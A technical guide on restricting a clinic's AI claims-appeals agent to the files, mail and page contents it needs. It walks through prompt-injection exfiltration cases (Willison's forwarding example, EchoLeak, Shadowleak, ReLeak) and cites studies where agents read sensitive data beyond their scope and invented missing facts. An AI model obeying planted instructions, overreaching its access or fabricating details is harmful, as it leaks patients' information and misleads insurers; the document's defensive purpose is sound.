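Sharing links can bypass folder limits. For example, an employee may create a link that opens a file for everyone in the organization and paste it into a letter or spreadsheet. If the agent's account counts as a member of the organization, the link may work for the agent too, even if the clinic never shared the file's folder with it. The tool server can prevent this by refusing web links as arguments, or by looking up the file behind a link and checking that its folder is allowed before opening it.

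Microsoft's Selected permissions should stop an app from reaching a file through a link meant for employees, because Microsoft says the app needs its own role on the file or on something that contains it. This protection doesn't apply if the app also has a broad permission.

### Search indexes

An agent that can't open another patient's file may still receive passages from it through a search index. A search index is a copy of the text of many files, arranged so that a program can quickly find words or similar passages. The program that builds the index typically has access to the whole drive, and a search can return passages from any indexed file. The path check never runs because the search request contains no path.

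The server therefore has to apply the folder limit to searches as well. Filtering the results afterward is safe if it happens before anything reaches the model, but it can make the search useless. Suppose the agent searches for "physical therapy" and the index returns the ten best matches from the whole drive. Hundreds of patients have had physical therapy, so all ten matches could belong to other patients, and the filter would leave nothing. It is better to search only the permitted folder, which requires the index to store each passage's location.

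An index can also be out of date. If it updates every night and a clerk moves a misfiled record out of "Denials" in the morning, the agent may still find the text there for the rest of the day. Result counts and file names can disclose information too. If the agent searches for a patient's name and "opioids", a reply that three files match but the agent may not open them would confirm that the patient has records mentioning opioids.

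The appeals agent doesn't need an index. One claim's folder might contain a dozen files, so the agent can list them and read the ones it needs. Leaving the search tool off the server removes the problem and barely limits the agent. An agent that answers questions about billing policy would need search, but the clinic could give it an index of policy documents that contains no patient files.

### Organizing folders by department, task or case

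Even a flawless path check provides little protection if the permitted folder contains more than the tool needs. The threat catalog *MCP-38* (2026) lists both tools with faulty path checks and tools that can access an entire home directory when they need only a subfolder. The protection a folder limit provides therefore depends on how the clinic has arranged its files.

| Layout | Folder the agent can read | Patients within reach | Share of all patients |
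|---|---|---|---|
| By department | /billing | 40,000 | 100% |
| By task | /billing/Denials | Up to 1,200 | Up to 3% |
| By case | /billing/Denials/claim-0417 | 1 | 0.0025% |

Many shared drives have a folder for each department, because staff get access by department. This suits staff who do several jobs, but it gives an agent with one job access to the files for all the department's other jobs.

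Organizing by task takes a single change to the drive, but the agent can reach more patients' files over time if nobody removes old ones. If the clinic closes 300 appeals a month, receives 300 new ones and leaves the closed ones in place, "Denials" will contain 4,800 claims after a year. Staff should move each claim to a separate folder when they close it. A name like "Denials-closed" is safe only if the server compares whole folder names.

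A separate folder for each case gives the tightest limit, but somebody has to collect the documents. The therapy notes probably belong in the patient's record, and a link to them from the claim's folder would fail the path check. Copying them into the folder creates a second set of patient information that can become outdated and that the clinic must later delete. A list of permitted files for each claim avoids the copies, but the claims software then has to keep the list correct. Each folder must also contain only that patient's documents. An insurer's payment report covering sixty patients would expose the other patients' information unless the server also restricts what the agent can read inside a file.

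In SharePoint, the clinic could enforce the case layout with a separate permission on each of 1,200 folders. Microsoft warns that SharePoint limits the number of resources with their own permissions, so this may not work for a large hospital. A program that grants and removes those permissions would need at least the owner role on the library, which is far more access than the appeals agent has. The clinic would have to keep that program's credential away from the tool server.

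Combining the task and case layouts is more practical for most clinics. The drive limits the server's account to "Denials" and "Drafts," and the server limits each appeal to its own claim's subfolders, so the drive needs only a few permissions.

This arrangement covers only documents already on the drive. If an insurer emails its denial letter, either a clerk has to save it to the claim's folder before the agent can read it, or the clinic has to give the agent some access to a mailbox.

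## Limiting email access

Staff decide what goes into a folder on the clinic's drive, but anyone who knows the billing office's email address can send it a message, and any message could contain text meant for an agent. The mailbox holds denial letters, patients' questions, payment reports and notes between colleagues, so a search for "MRI" could return messages about dozens of patients. An agent with full access to the mailbox can also send mail, so it can read patient information and pass it to someone outside the clinic without any other tool.

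The clinic can avoid giving the agent access to email by having a clerk save each emailed denial letter to the claim's folder. At 30 seconds a letter, the 1,200 open denials would take ten hours, which a small clinic may find acceptable. A larger billing office will probably want the agent to find the letters itself.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A tool that can read and send email provides all three, because stored messages are private data, new mail from outside is untrusted content, and sending is external communication. In Willison's example, an attacker emails someone's AI assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages,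 then delete them.

Attackers have started writing emails for AI agents to read. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with false bills of around $88,000 addressed to financial controllers, but they also contained instructions that an email agent could read and a person couldn't see. The campaign is evidence that criminals are trying this attack, but it doesn't show that the attack works.

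Willison advises against combining the three capabilities. He distrusts products that promise to detect malicious instructions, and says that catching 95 percent of attacks would be a failing grade in web security. Even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's test sometimes followed planted instructions, and strangers can email a mailbox repeatedly.

The appeals agent has to read therapy notes, which are private data, and denial letters, which are untrusted content because they come from outside. The capability to remove is therefore external communication, and removing it disrupts little because the clerk sends the finished appeal herself.

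The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can't communicate externally could still follow a planted instruction to delete an insurer's letter or put a false date in a draft, so the clinic also has to consider each operation separately.

### EchoLeak and later Copilot flaws

An agent without a "send" operation can sometimes still communicate externally. In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, couldn't send email on its own, but a flaw could have let an outsider use it to steal data. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

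In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence. She didn't have to open it. When she later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal information and follow the instructions in it. Displaying the answer then triggered an automatic web request that carried the data to the attacker. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its removal of outside links from answers, and its list of approved web domains.

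Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published its findings on June 11. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production AI system, but Willison lists similar attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Slack going back to at least April 2023.

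*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a related flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request that sent the data out might not have appeared in any log on the user's computer or network. A clinic using a similar agent could therefore miss a leak even if it checked its own logs.

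Copilot was still vulnerable after the 2025 fix. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to extract data from Copilot by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data left through images in Copilot's answers, files it created, and code it ran. Microsoft fixed all three on its servers between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no affected customers.

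Microsoft can fix Copilot for every customer, but when a clinic connects a mailbox tool to an agent that also has other companies' tools, no vendor is responsible for the combination. The clinic has to find the ways data could leave itself. For the appeals agent, the host application should show the model's output as plain text and load no images or links from the web. The clinic should leave out tools that open web pages or run code, and let the tool server connect only to the mail system, the drive and the claims system.

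### What Exchange Online and Gmail can enforce

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. If an administrator approves the ordinary Mail.Read permission for an app that runs without a signed-in user, the app can read every mailbox in the organization, including those of doctors and the personnel department. Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that such permissions lead to "over-privileged applications" when it announced a narrower alternative, role-based access control for applications.

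Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how to limit an app to specific mailboxes. The administrator assigns the app a role, such as "Application Mail.Read," and chooses the mailboxes it covers, which can be those of a group's members. In Gmail, a user normally approves an app's access to their own account, and the approved scopes determine what the app can do there. The table compares Microsoft's roles with the scopes Google lists.

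| What the app can do | Exchange Online role | Gmail scope |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects but not message text | Mail.ReadBasic | gmail.metadata |
| Read whole messages | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly |
| Write drafts | Mail.ReadWrite, which can also change and delete messages but not send | gmail.compose, which can also send |
| Send | Mail.Send | gmail.send |
| Change mailbox settings | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | gmail.settings.basic, which includes filters |
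| Read only one folder or label | None | None |

Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending, so a clinic that wants an agent to write drafts but not send them has to rely on its tool server to block sending. Exchange has separate permissions for drafting and sending, but an app that can write drafts there can also delete messages, such as letters from an insurer.

The first row is less protective than it looks, because subject lines, like folder names, can reveal PHI.

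Google sorts scopes by how much user data they expose, not by how dangerous they are to a clinic. It puts gmail.metadata in its strictest category and gmail.send in a milder one, but gmail.send is the more dangerous scope to give an agent that already has patient files from another tool.

Exchange's limits can fail in a similar way to SharePoint's. Permissions granted in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's general identity system, add to the roles an administrator assigns in Exchange. If the appeals agent has Mail.Read for one mailbox in Exchange but also an old, unrestricted Mail.Read in Entra, it can read every mailbox. Microsoft's command for testing an app's access ignores Entra permissions, so it could report that a doctor's mailbox is out of scope when the agent can read it. As with SharePoint, a harmless test request from the tool server is a better check.

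Changes to these roles take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach an app, and the longer delays affect apps in active use. In an emergency, the clinic should therefore shut down the tool server first and change the role afterward.

#### One folder or label

Neither Microsoft nor Google offers an app permission limited to a single folder or label, though the names of some permissions could be misread that way. Exchange's MailboxFolder.Read role covers all the folders in a mailbox, and gmail.labels lets an app see and edit the labels themselves.

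Outlook and Gmail each offer a partial way to limit which messages an agent can read. Outlook users can share a single folder with a colleague, so a clinic might create a user account for the agent and share only a "Denials" folder with it. Whether this works would depend on how the app signs in and which permissions it has, so the clinic should test it before relying on it. In Gmail, some permissions for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside the mail window, let the add-on view messages only while the user is running it. A clerk could open the denial letter for claim 0417 and start the agent from there. This would require her to be present for every appeal, as she already is.

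### Separating denial letters from other mail

Most clinics can work around the missing folder permission by creating a shared mailbox, asking insurers to send denials there, and giving the agent access to only that mailbox. Microsoft or Google then enforces the limit. In Exchange, the administrator restricts the agent's role to the new mailbox. In Gmail, the clinic can give the agent its own account and should avoid domain-wide delegation, which can let one service account act for every user in the organization.

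Some insurers will keep writing to the old address. The clinic can add a rule to the old mailbox that copies relevant messages to the new one, but such rules are crude. One that looks for the word "denial" will miss a letter headed "adverse benefit determination" and will copy a patient's angry email about her denial. An outsider can also include the word on purpose to get a message copied. The rule should redirect messages with the original sender intact, because forwarding may replace the insurer's address with the clinic's own and make any later check on the sender useless.

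A third approach is to have the tool server filter messages before it returns anything. This is the only one of the three that can limit the agent to a single claim. For the appeals agent, the filter could work like this:

```
find_claim_mail(token):
    claim = look up the claim number in the token
    search the "denials" mailbox, folder "Open"
    keep a message only if:
        its sender is the insurer on this claim
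        the mail system has verified the sender's domain
        it arrived after the clinic filed the claim
        it contains the claim number
    return at most 5 messages
```

The model supplies no search terms, so a planted instruction can't widen the search. The server also checks whether the mail system has verified the sender's domain, because anyone can type an insurer's address in the "From" line. A verified message is still untrusted, because an attacker may have taken over an account at the insurer, or the insurer may have pasted in text from someone else.

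The filter will miss some letters, such as one with a mistyped claim number. The agent should then report that it found nothing, and the clerk can look for the letter herself. Letting the agent search more widely when the filter fails would give it the broadest access in the cases where something is already wrong.

The filter's code can have flaws, as the path checks in the Filesystem server did. If the filter reads from a dedicated mailbox, a flaw exposes the denial letters but not the rest of the office's mail. A clinic that can manage only one of these measures should start with the mailbox.

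### Eight operations and the appeals agent

Many ready-made mailbox tools bundle all of an email program's functions. The clinic should decide on them one at a time.

| Operation | Appeals agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Limited | Only the fixed search for the current claim |
| Read | Allowed | Only the messages that search returns |
| Open attachment | Allowed | The denial letter is often an attachment; only from those same messages |
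| Draft | Withheld | The agent saves its draft on the shared drive |
| Send | Withheld | The clerk sends the appeal |
| Forward | Withheld | Forwarding is sending, and it can take a whole conversation and its attachments along |
| Delete | Withheld | The clinic needs the letters as evidence, and an attacker could use deletion to hide what happened |
| Create rule | Withheld | A rule keeps working after the appeal ends |

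The last row is easy to overlook, but short-lived tokens don't protect against changes that remain after the tokens expire. Suppose a planted instruction gets an agent to create a rule that copies all mail from one insurer to an outside address. The rule keeps copying messages for months after the clerk closes the appeal and the agent's token expires.

Because drafts are kept on the drive, the agent needs only Mail.Read in Exchange or gmail.readonly in Gmail, neither of which allows it to send, delete or create rules. Microsoft or Google will refuse those operations even if the tool server has a flaw. If the clinic wanted drafts to appear in the clerk's email program instead, it would have to grant Mail.ReadWrite or gmail.compose and depend on its own server to block the other operations those permissions allow.

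Tools other than email can also send messages. A calendar tool that can invite people to a meeting can usually send them text the agent chooses, so it belongs in the same category as tools that send email. As with files on the drive, permission to open an attachment doesn't limit what the agent reads inside it.

### Recipient allowlists

Some agents have to send email. An agent that arranges appointments is of little use if it can't write to patients, and a clinic might eventually want the appeals agent to email appeals to insurers that accept them that way. A recipient allowlist limits where these messages can go.

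The narrowest allowlist for claim 0417 contains only the appeals address of that patient's insurer. If the clinic used one list of all 30 insurers it deals with, an agent that was hijacked or made a mistake could send the patient's therapy notes to any of 29 insurers with no reason to receive them. Because a denial letter can contain a false address, the server should take the address from the claims system, and the agent must not be able to add entries.

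The server has to check every recipient, including those in the copy and blind-copy fields, against a list of approved recipients. Listing whole addresses is safer than listing domains. An entry for an insurer's domain covers thousands of employees, and an entry for a public provider such as gmail.com covers anyone who opens an account. As a second check, an administrator can usually add a rule in the mail system that rejects messages from the agent's account to any address not on the list. In Exchange, the Mail.Send role lets an app send as any user whose mailbox is in its scope, so the clinic should restrict that role to the agent's mailbox. Otherwise the agent could write to an insurer in a doctor's name.

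An allowlist checks only the recipient's address, so the correct insurer can still receive another patient's notes. The server can prevent part of this by attaching only files that belong to the claim, but it can't easily detect whether the agent has typed another patient's history into the letter. An email allowlist also doesn't stop data from leaving by another route, as happened in EchoLeak.

### Approval by a person

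*Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* (Egbon, 2026) warns against letting an AI send email without the user's approval. This is sound advice for someone who sends a few messages a day through an assistant, but it offers less protection in a billing office, where a clerk may have dozens of nearly identical letters to approve.

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with prescribing software. Doctors override a large share of its warnings about possible drug interactions and allergies, partly because so many are irrelevant to the patient. Requests to approve an agent's email have the same weakness, since almost every email will be fine. However, a clerk reading an email has more to judge by than a doctor dismissing a pop-up, so override rates for drug warnings can't be used to estimate how many bad emails the clerk would miss.

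The time required also discourages careful review. Spending two minutes on each appeal for the 1,200 open denials would take 40 hours, while spending ten seconds on each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If one draft in 200 contained another patient's information, six of the 1,200 would, and a clerk who caught five of them would still send one.

The clinic can make approval more reliable by asking the clerk for it less often. Ordinary code should automatically reject a wrong recipient or another patient's file, so that she can concentrate on the letter. The approval screen should show the actual recipients, text and attachments, because a summary written by the model could omit something she needs to see. The server must then send exactly what she approved, and ask for approval again if the agent changes anything.

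Having a clerk send the appeal herself is a somewhat better safeguard than having her click "approve," because nothing leaves the clinic unless she opens the draft, attaches the documents and addresses the message. She can still do all that without reading closely. A clinic can check how closely its clerks read by occasionally adding test drafts that contain an invented patient's details, blocking them from being sent, and counting how many the clerks catch.

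## Limiting what is read inside a document

A folder limit or a mailbox filter can restrict the agent to the right file and still let it read far more than it needs. Suppose the clerk's next appeal, claim 0582, concerns a denied knee MRI. To save time, a colleague has exported the patient's whole chart to the claim's folder as a 300-page PDF. The token, the path check and the drive's permissions all let the agent open the PDF, but the appeal seems to need only four pages.

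The server has to leave out the other 296 pages before it replies, because filtering the draft is too late. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument for health records in general.

An agent's final answer may not show what the agent read. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that required no patient identifiers and planted traceable fake ones in the records. Under the strictest of four privacy policies, three of the models still fetched identifiers in some trials. In 48 to 93 percent of the calls that fetched identifiers, depending on the model, none of the planted identifiers appeared in the final answer.

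### The chart for claim 0582

| Pages | Contents | Does the agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Order for an MRI of the left knee | Yes |
| 214 | Orthopedic exam note | Yes, the findings on the knee |
| 231 | Physical therapist's summary, received by fax | Yes, as proof of earlier treatment |
| 291 | Denial letter | Yes, for the insurer's reasons |
| 2 and 12 | Daughter's phone number; illnesses of the patient's mother and brother | No |
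| 40–75 | Psychiatric history | No |
| 80–190 | Blood tests and other unrelated results | No |
| All others | Other visits, consent forms, insurance cards | No |

Even the relevant pages contain details the appeal doesn't need. The exam note on page 214 records that the patient takes an antidepressant and that her daughter drives her to appointments.

### Four ways to return less

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
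|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting pages or sections | The chart and a list of pages or headings | Those pages, unchanged | Unrelated details share the page, or a note continues on the next one |
| Extracting fields | The selected pages and a blank form | The form, with a value or "not found" in each field | A wrong value looks as tidy as a right one; an unusual fact has no field |
| Masking identifiers | Text | The same text with names, numbers and addresses replaced | Software misses some identifiers and removes some medical terms |
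| Summarizing | The chart and a fixed question | A few sentences | The summary omits, distorts or invents facts |

Selecting pages keeps the original wording, which an insurer will want to see. The clerk can mark the pages, or a program can pick them by document type if the record system records it. At a minute per appeal, marking pages for all 1,200 open denials would take the clerk 20 hours.

The agent shouldn't choose which parts of a document it reads. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents through 1,182 simulated tasks, each of which could be completed within a scope the researchers had set. The agents took in sensitive data from outside that scope in 6.8 to 52 percent of cases. The researchers also gave five of the agents a prompt warning against this, but each still did it at more than half its original rate.

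Marking a page "confidential" isn't a substitute for withholding it. Some PrivacyPeek cases included such a notice in the sensitive text, and the researchers later asked each agent for the protected fact. Five agents disclosed the fact more often than in cases without the notice, and only three disclosed it noticeably less often.

Extracting fields narrows the result further. For claim 0582, the clinic's tool could return this:

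```
{"claim": "0582",
 "denial_reasons": {"page": 291, "values": [
    "no record of 6 weeks of physical therapy",
    "no record of anti-inflammatory drugs"]},
 "imaging_order": {"page": 212, "study": "MRI, left knee",
    "date": "2026-09-14"},
 "exam_findings": {"page": 214,
    "quote": "Knee locks on stairs. McMurray test positive."},
 "earlier_treatment": [
    {"type": "physical therapy", "page": 231, "visits": 12,
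     "from": "2026-07-06", "to": "2026-08-24"},
    {"type": "anti-inflammatory drugs", "value": "not found"}]}
```

The agent can now argue that the patient had seven weeks of therapy, and the clerk can check each value against its page. The agent no longer receives the details about the antidepressant and the daughter because the form has no field for them. The riskiest field is "quote," since it accepts free text. The server can cap its length and confirm that the words appear on page 214, but a short, accurate quotation can still contain something irrelevant.

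### Masked text and de-identified data

This kind of trimming is different from de-identification, which has a specific meaning under HIPAA. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) notes that HIPAA recognizes two ways to de-identify data, and that de-identified data falls outside the Privacy Rule. The first, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 categories of identifiers, including names, record numbers and most dates. The second requires an expert to determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

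The form for claim 0582 includes a claim number and exact treatment dates, so it is still PHI, and the clinic still needs a contract with any outside host. The dates have to stay because the appeal must show that the therapy lasted at least six weeks. De-identification is useful for research, where it rarely matters who the patient is, but an insurer needs to know that to pay a claim.

A chart without names would also fail the minimum necessary standard here, since it would still include 36 pages of psychiatric history. Removing names doesn't always hide the patient's identity, either. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

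Masking is still worth adding after the other steps, because the model usually doesn't need the patient's name. In Lee's experiment, answers were not clearly more complete when a model had fetched identifiers, although the quality ratings were too inconsistent to rule out a small benefit.

### How accurately software removes identifiers

Masking software can miss an identifier or remove something that isn't one. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measured both errors. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) used 300 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) used 500 synthetic Greek discharge summaries, and Palacios and colleagues used 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan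 and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from a UK hospital group. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) included 204 Canadian referral letters. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) reports results for general models given only a prompt.

| Text | Software | Identifiers missed | Wrong removals |
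|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp notes | Model trained at the same hospital | 1.1% | 0.24% of other text |
| Greek summaries | Morpheus | 3.4% | 2.8% of the clinical terms checked |
| Texas cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.7% of removals |
| UK reports | Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 5.0% | 7.2% of removals |
| UK reports | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 7.6% | 12.6% of removals |
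| Canadian letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9% | 25% of removals |
| Dutch notes | GPT-4o | 35% | 89% of removals |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the researchers counted different things as identifiers and measured wrong removals differently. GPT-4o, for instance, was also instructed to mask rare diseases and holidays. On the same Antwerp notes, the locally trained model missed slightly fewer identifiers than two human annotators, who missed 1.2 and 1.5 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, missed 15.8 percent.

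Removing nearly all identifiers can still leave at least one in many documents. Morpheus removed 96.6 percent of identifiers, yet 42 percent of the summaries kept at least one. Most of the remaining identifiers were parts of the hospital's name or address. About 10 percent of the summaries kept information linked to the patient, usually a fragment such as a month and year, and three kept a complete identifier, including two relatives' phone numbers. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a locally run 7-billion-parameter model left a name in 4 of 3,000 emergency department notes, and one of those names was a patient's.

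Masking leaves more identifiers exposed in long charts. At ten identifiers per page, a 300-page chart contains 3,000, and a 1.1 percent miss rate leaves 33 unmasked. Four pages contain 40, and the same rate leaves fewer than one on average. The clinic should therefore select pages first and mask only those. Accuracy may also fall with length. In tests by Aghakasiri and colleagues, a score combining both kinds of error dropped by 5 to 25 percent as documents grew longer, and the longest had only about 4,500 words.

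#### Identifiers that only locals recognize

General software often misses abbreviations, building names and pager numbers that mean something only at one hospital. Palacios and colleagues traced 61 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 211 misses to such identifiers. When they described these types in the prompt, the model caught 48 of the 61, but it also removed more ordinary text.

The human answer key had similar gaps. The models had removed hundreds of items that the annotators hadn't marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of these judged all of them to be real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the key for the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. On those notes, the recall of the original prompt (the share of identifiers it removed) fell from 97.2 to 84.7 percent, although the model's output was unchanged. The drop overstates the problem for the whole set because these notes were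 chosen for their large discrepancies, but it shows that errors in the key can distort a published miss rate.

#### Medical terms that look like names

The exam finding for claim 0582 includes the McMurray test, in which a doctor bends and turns the knee to check for torn cartilage. A program that looks for surnames might remove "McMurray." In the Morpheus evaluation, 143 of the 190 clinical terms that the software altered were drug names or terms named after people. Morpheus replaces removed text with a realistic substitute, so the letter could cite the test under the wrong name, with nothing to mark the change.

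Orthopedic text seems especially prone to this. In the UK study, GPT-4 scored 0.949 out of 1 on general pathology reports but 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and joints. Kuo and colleagues point out that the X-ray reports have less structure and mention many fractures named after people.

Some wrong removals, such as a missing "the," are harmless. To find out how many matter, Aghakasiri and colleagues had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 of Llama 3.3's mistakes on the referral letters. They judged that 89 changed clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 67 of those as serious. On a set of US discharge summaries, the figure was 252 out of 500.

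A second automatic check may add little. The one in Morpheus scans outgoing text for patterns such as phone numbers, and it flagged 2 of the 271 identifiers that the first pass had left in. Only seven of the 271 were of types it was designed to find, but it missed five of those.

### A separate component that reads the original

Finding the four pages requires reading the whole chart. If no clerk does this, the clinic can use a second model that can open the chart but has no other tools, and pass only its output to the appeals agent. Running this model on the clinic's own hardware avoids disclosing all 300 pages to an outside company.

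The agent should not be able to ask this reader arbitrary questions, because one such as "What else is in the chart?" would return a summary of the psychiatric history. The server can instead send a fixed question for each denial reason, such as "What physical therapy did the patient have for this knee, and when?"

An instruction planted in the chart could still influence the reader's answer. But the reader can't send mail or open other files, so the damage is limited to what it returns. The form restricts this further, because a field that accepts only a date can't pass on a sentence addressed to the agent.

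Free-text summaries are harder to control. In Kuo's tests, the small model Gemma 7B was supposed to copy reports with the identifiers removed, but added treatment recommendations and an injury "sustained one month back" that the original didn't mention. An invented injury could seriously mislead an insurer about a knee. Gemma 7B dates from 2024, and the better models in the study didn't invent such details. Even so, it is safer to have the reader return page and line numbers and let ordinary code copy the original words.

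*Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a separate model only to label documents. The model reads each clinic document once and records how sensitive it is and which roles may receive it, and a fixed program enforces the label from then on. A denial letter that arrives later can't change an existing label. But one label for a 300-page chart would either block the therapy summary or release the psychiatric history, so the clinic would have to split the chart first. The roles also need care because, under the labeling model's instructions, clinical records go to clinical staff and financial records go to billing, which would deny the appeals agent the therapy notes it needs.

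It also matters when sensitive identifiers are removed. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyzes denied claims and ends with a compliance agent that reviews the draft report. In a test on synthetic claims, the agent removed all 280 sensitive identifiers that the evaluation had found. This protects the report's readers, but it doesn't limit what the drafting model reads, because the review happens after drafting.

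### Scanned faxes and free text

The therapist's summary on page 231 is a fax, so the PDF contains a picture of the page and perhaps no text. The server has to run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text. OCR can misread a name so that the masking software misses it, or turn "7 weeks" into "1 week", which could cause the appeal to fail.

Most accuracy figures come from clean text. The Morpheus evaluation, for example, skipped the software's OCR stage. The Canadian referral letters are an exception, because they included scanned and handwritten pages and the researchers imitated OCR errors in some of the identifiers. On these letters, Llama 3.3 missed 0.9 percent of the identifying words, while Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, missed 24 percent.

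If the server gives the agent a picture of the page, the agent can still read words that were masked only in the underlying text. The server must either return only the masked text or black out the same areas in the picture. It should also report pages that it can't read reliably, so that the clerk can type in the two dates from page 231 herself.

Even legible free text can expose sensitive details. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* states that clinical letters and notes are likely to contain details of family circumstances, sexual orientation or a patient's sex life. Masking software leaves these details in place because they aren't identifiers. Only a limit on topics, such as the form's list of fields, keeps them out.

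### When trimming removes a necessary fact

The form for claim 0582 doesn't explain why the insurer found no record of anti-inflammatory drugs, and the four selected pages don't mention any. Page 140, among the blood tests that looked unrelated, shows that the patient has kidney disease, which makes these drugs dangerous for her. Without that page, the appeal leaves one of the insurer's two reasons unanswered.

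An agent that lacks a fact it needs may look elsewhere or make something up. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents a summary for filling in a form but left the more sensitive source files accessible. Some summaries were complete and others lacked one required fact. The forms also encouraged agents to volunteer extra information. In one scenario, the agent completed a medical intake and insurance pre-authorization form. GPT-5.4 opened 16.7 percent of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 58.3 percent when it wasn't.

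In a job application scenario, three models invented the missing email address in every run. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an address is easy to make up because its format is predictable. Dates also have a predictable format, so an agent that lacks the end date of the patient's therapy might make up a plausible one. That could do more harm than reading an extra page, because the clinic would send the insurer a false statement.

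A complete summary didn't always help. In a travel scenario, several models opened more sensitive sources when they had all the facts, apparently because the form's suggestions then influenced them more. Explicit restrictions in the prompt also worked poorly. Agents completed only 30 percent of tasks, and they still disclosed unauthorized information in 77 percent of those.

These results favor moving the full chart out of the claim's folder to where only the extraction component can read it. The agent then needs an acceptable way to finish without the missing fact. It can write "[clerk to confirm: anti-inflammatory drugs]" in the draft, or call a tool that asks the clerk for more pages on one of the denial reasons. The clerk, who knows the patient's chart or can search it, then adds page 140. If the same kind of fact is often missing, the clinic can add a field for "reason a treatment was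 unsuitable" to the form.

A program can also compare every date and number in the draft with the form and flag any that don't match. Campos and colleagues used a similar check to evaluate their system and could trace 98 percent of the figures in its reports to the evidence it had received. Comparing the draft with the form would catch an invented therapy date, but not a false statement without numbers.

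How much to trim depends on which error does more harm. An extra paragraph about the knee exposes little, and leaving it out could mean the patient doesn't get her scan, so the form can allow more there. The clinic should require a specific reason to include the psychiatric pages, even though one of them will occasionally matter.

### Directing work without seeing the content

For some jobs, the model doesn't need to read the documents at all. Mahabaleshwara (2026), in *How to Build a Privacy-First Medical Image De-Identification Agent*, connects Claude to a local tool server that removes patient details from medical images. With the server's six tools, Claude can start a job, follow its progress and report which files need manual review, while a program on the user's machine reads the images and removes identifying text from both the pixels and the attached data. The program writes its own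 audit reports, so the user can check what Claude says about a job. The design protects patient privacy only if the tools' replies, including any file names, also contain no patient details.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to research data. The model proposes rules for scoring patients, but its tools return only statistics about the patients as a group and measures of how well each rule works.

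*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general version on 60 synthetic office and programming tasks. A local program turned each file into a short description with fixed fields, such as "document," "restricted" and "contains dates." A cloud model planned the work from these descriptions, and local software carried it out. With the model Kimi K2.5, the plans scored 0.81, compared with 0.84 when the model was given everything, and none of the sensitive items reached it. Ordinary masking produced slightly better plans but let 16.5 percent of the sensitive items through. The scores measure whether the model chose the right operations, not how well it could write a letter.

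The appeals agent could use such descriptions to sort the chart. It would see "page 212, imaging order" and request that page. The list would have to show pages 40 to 75 as "other," since page labels can reveal as much as folder names. PlanTwin also adds up what has been disclosed to the planner about each file and refuses further details beyond a set limit. A clinic could similarly let the agent read eight pages per appeal before a clerk must approve more.

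The agent needs the clinical facts to write the argument, but not the patient's identity. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a client that replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with markers such as "[NAME_1]" before they reach the model, then restores the real values when the model passes the markers to another tool. The clinic's server could similarly fill in the patient's name and member number from the claims system when it saves a draft.

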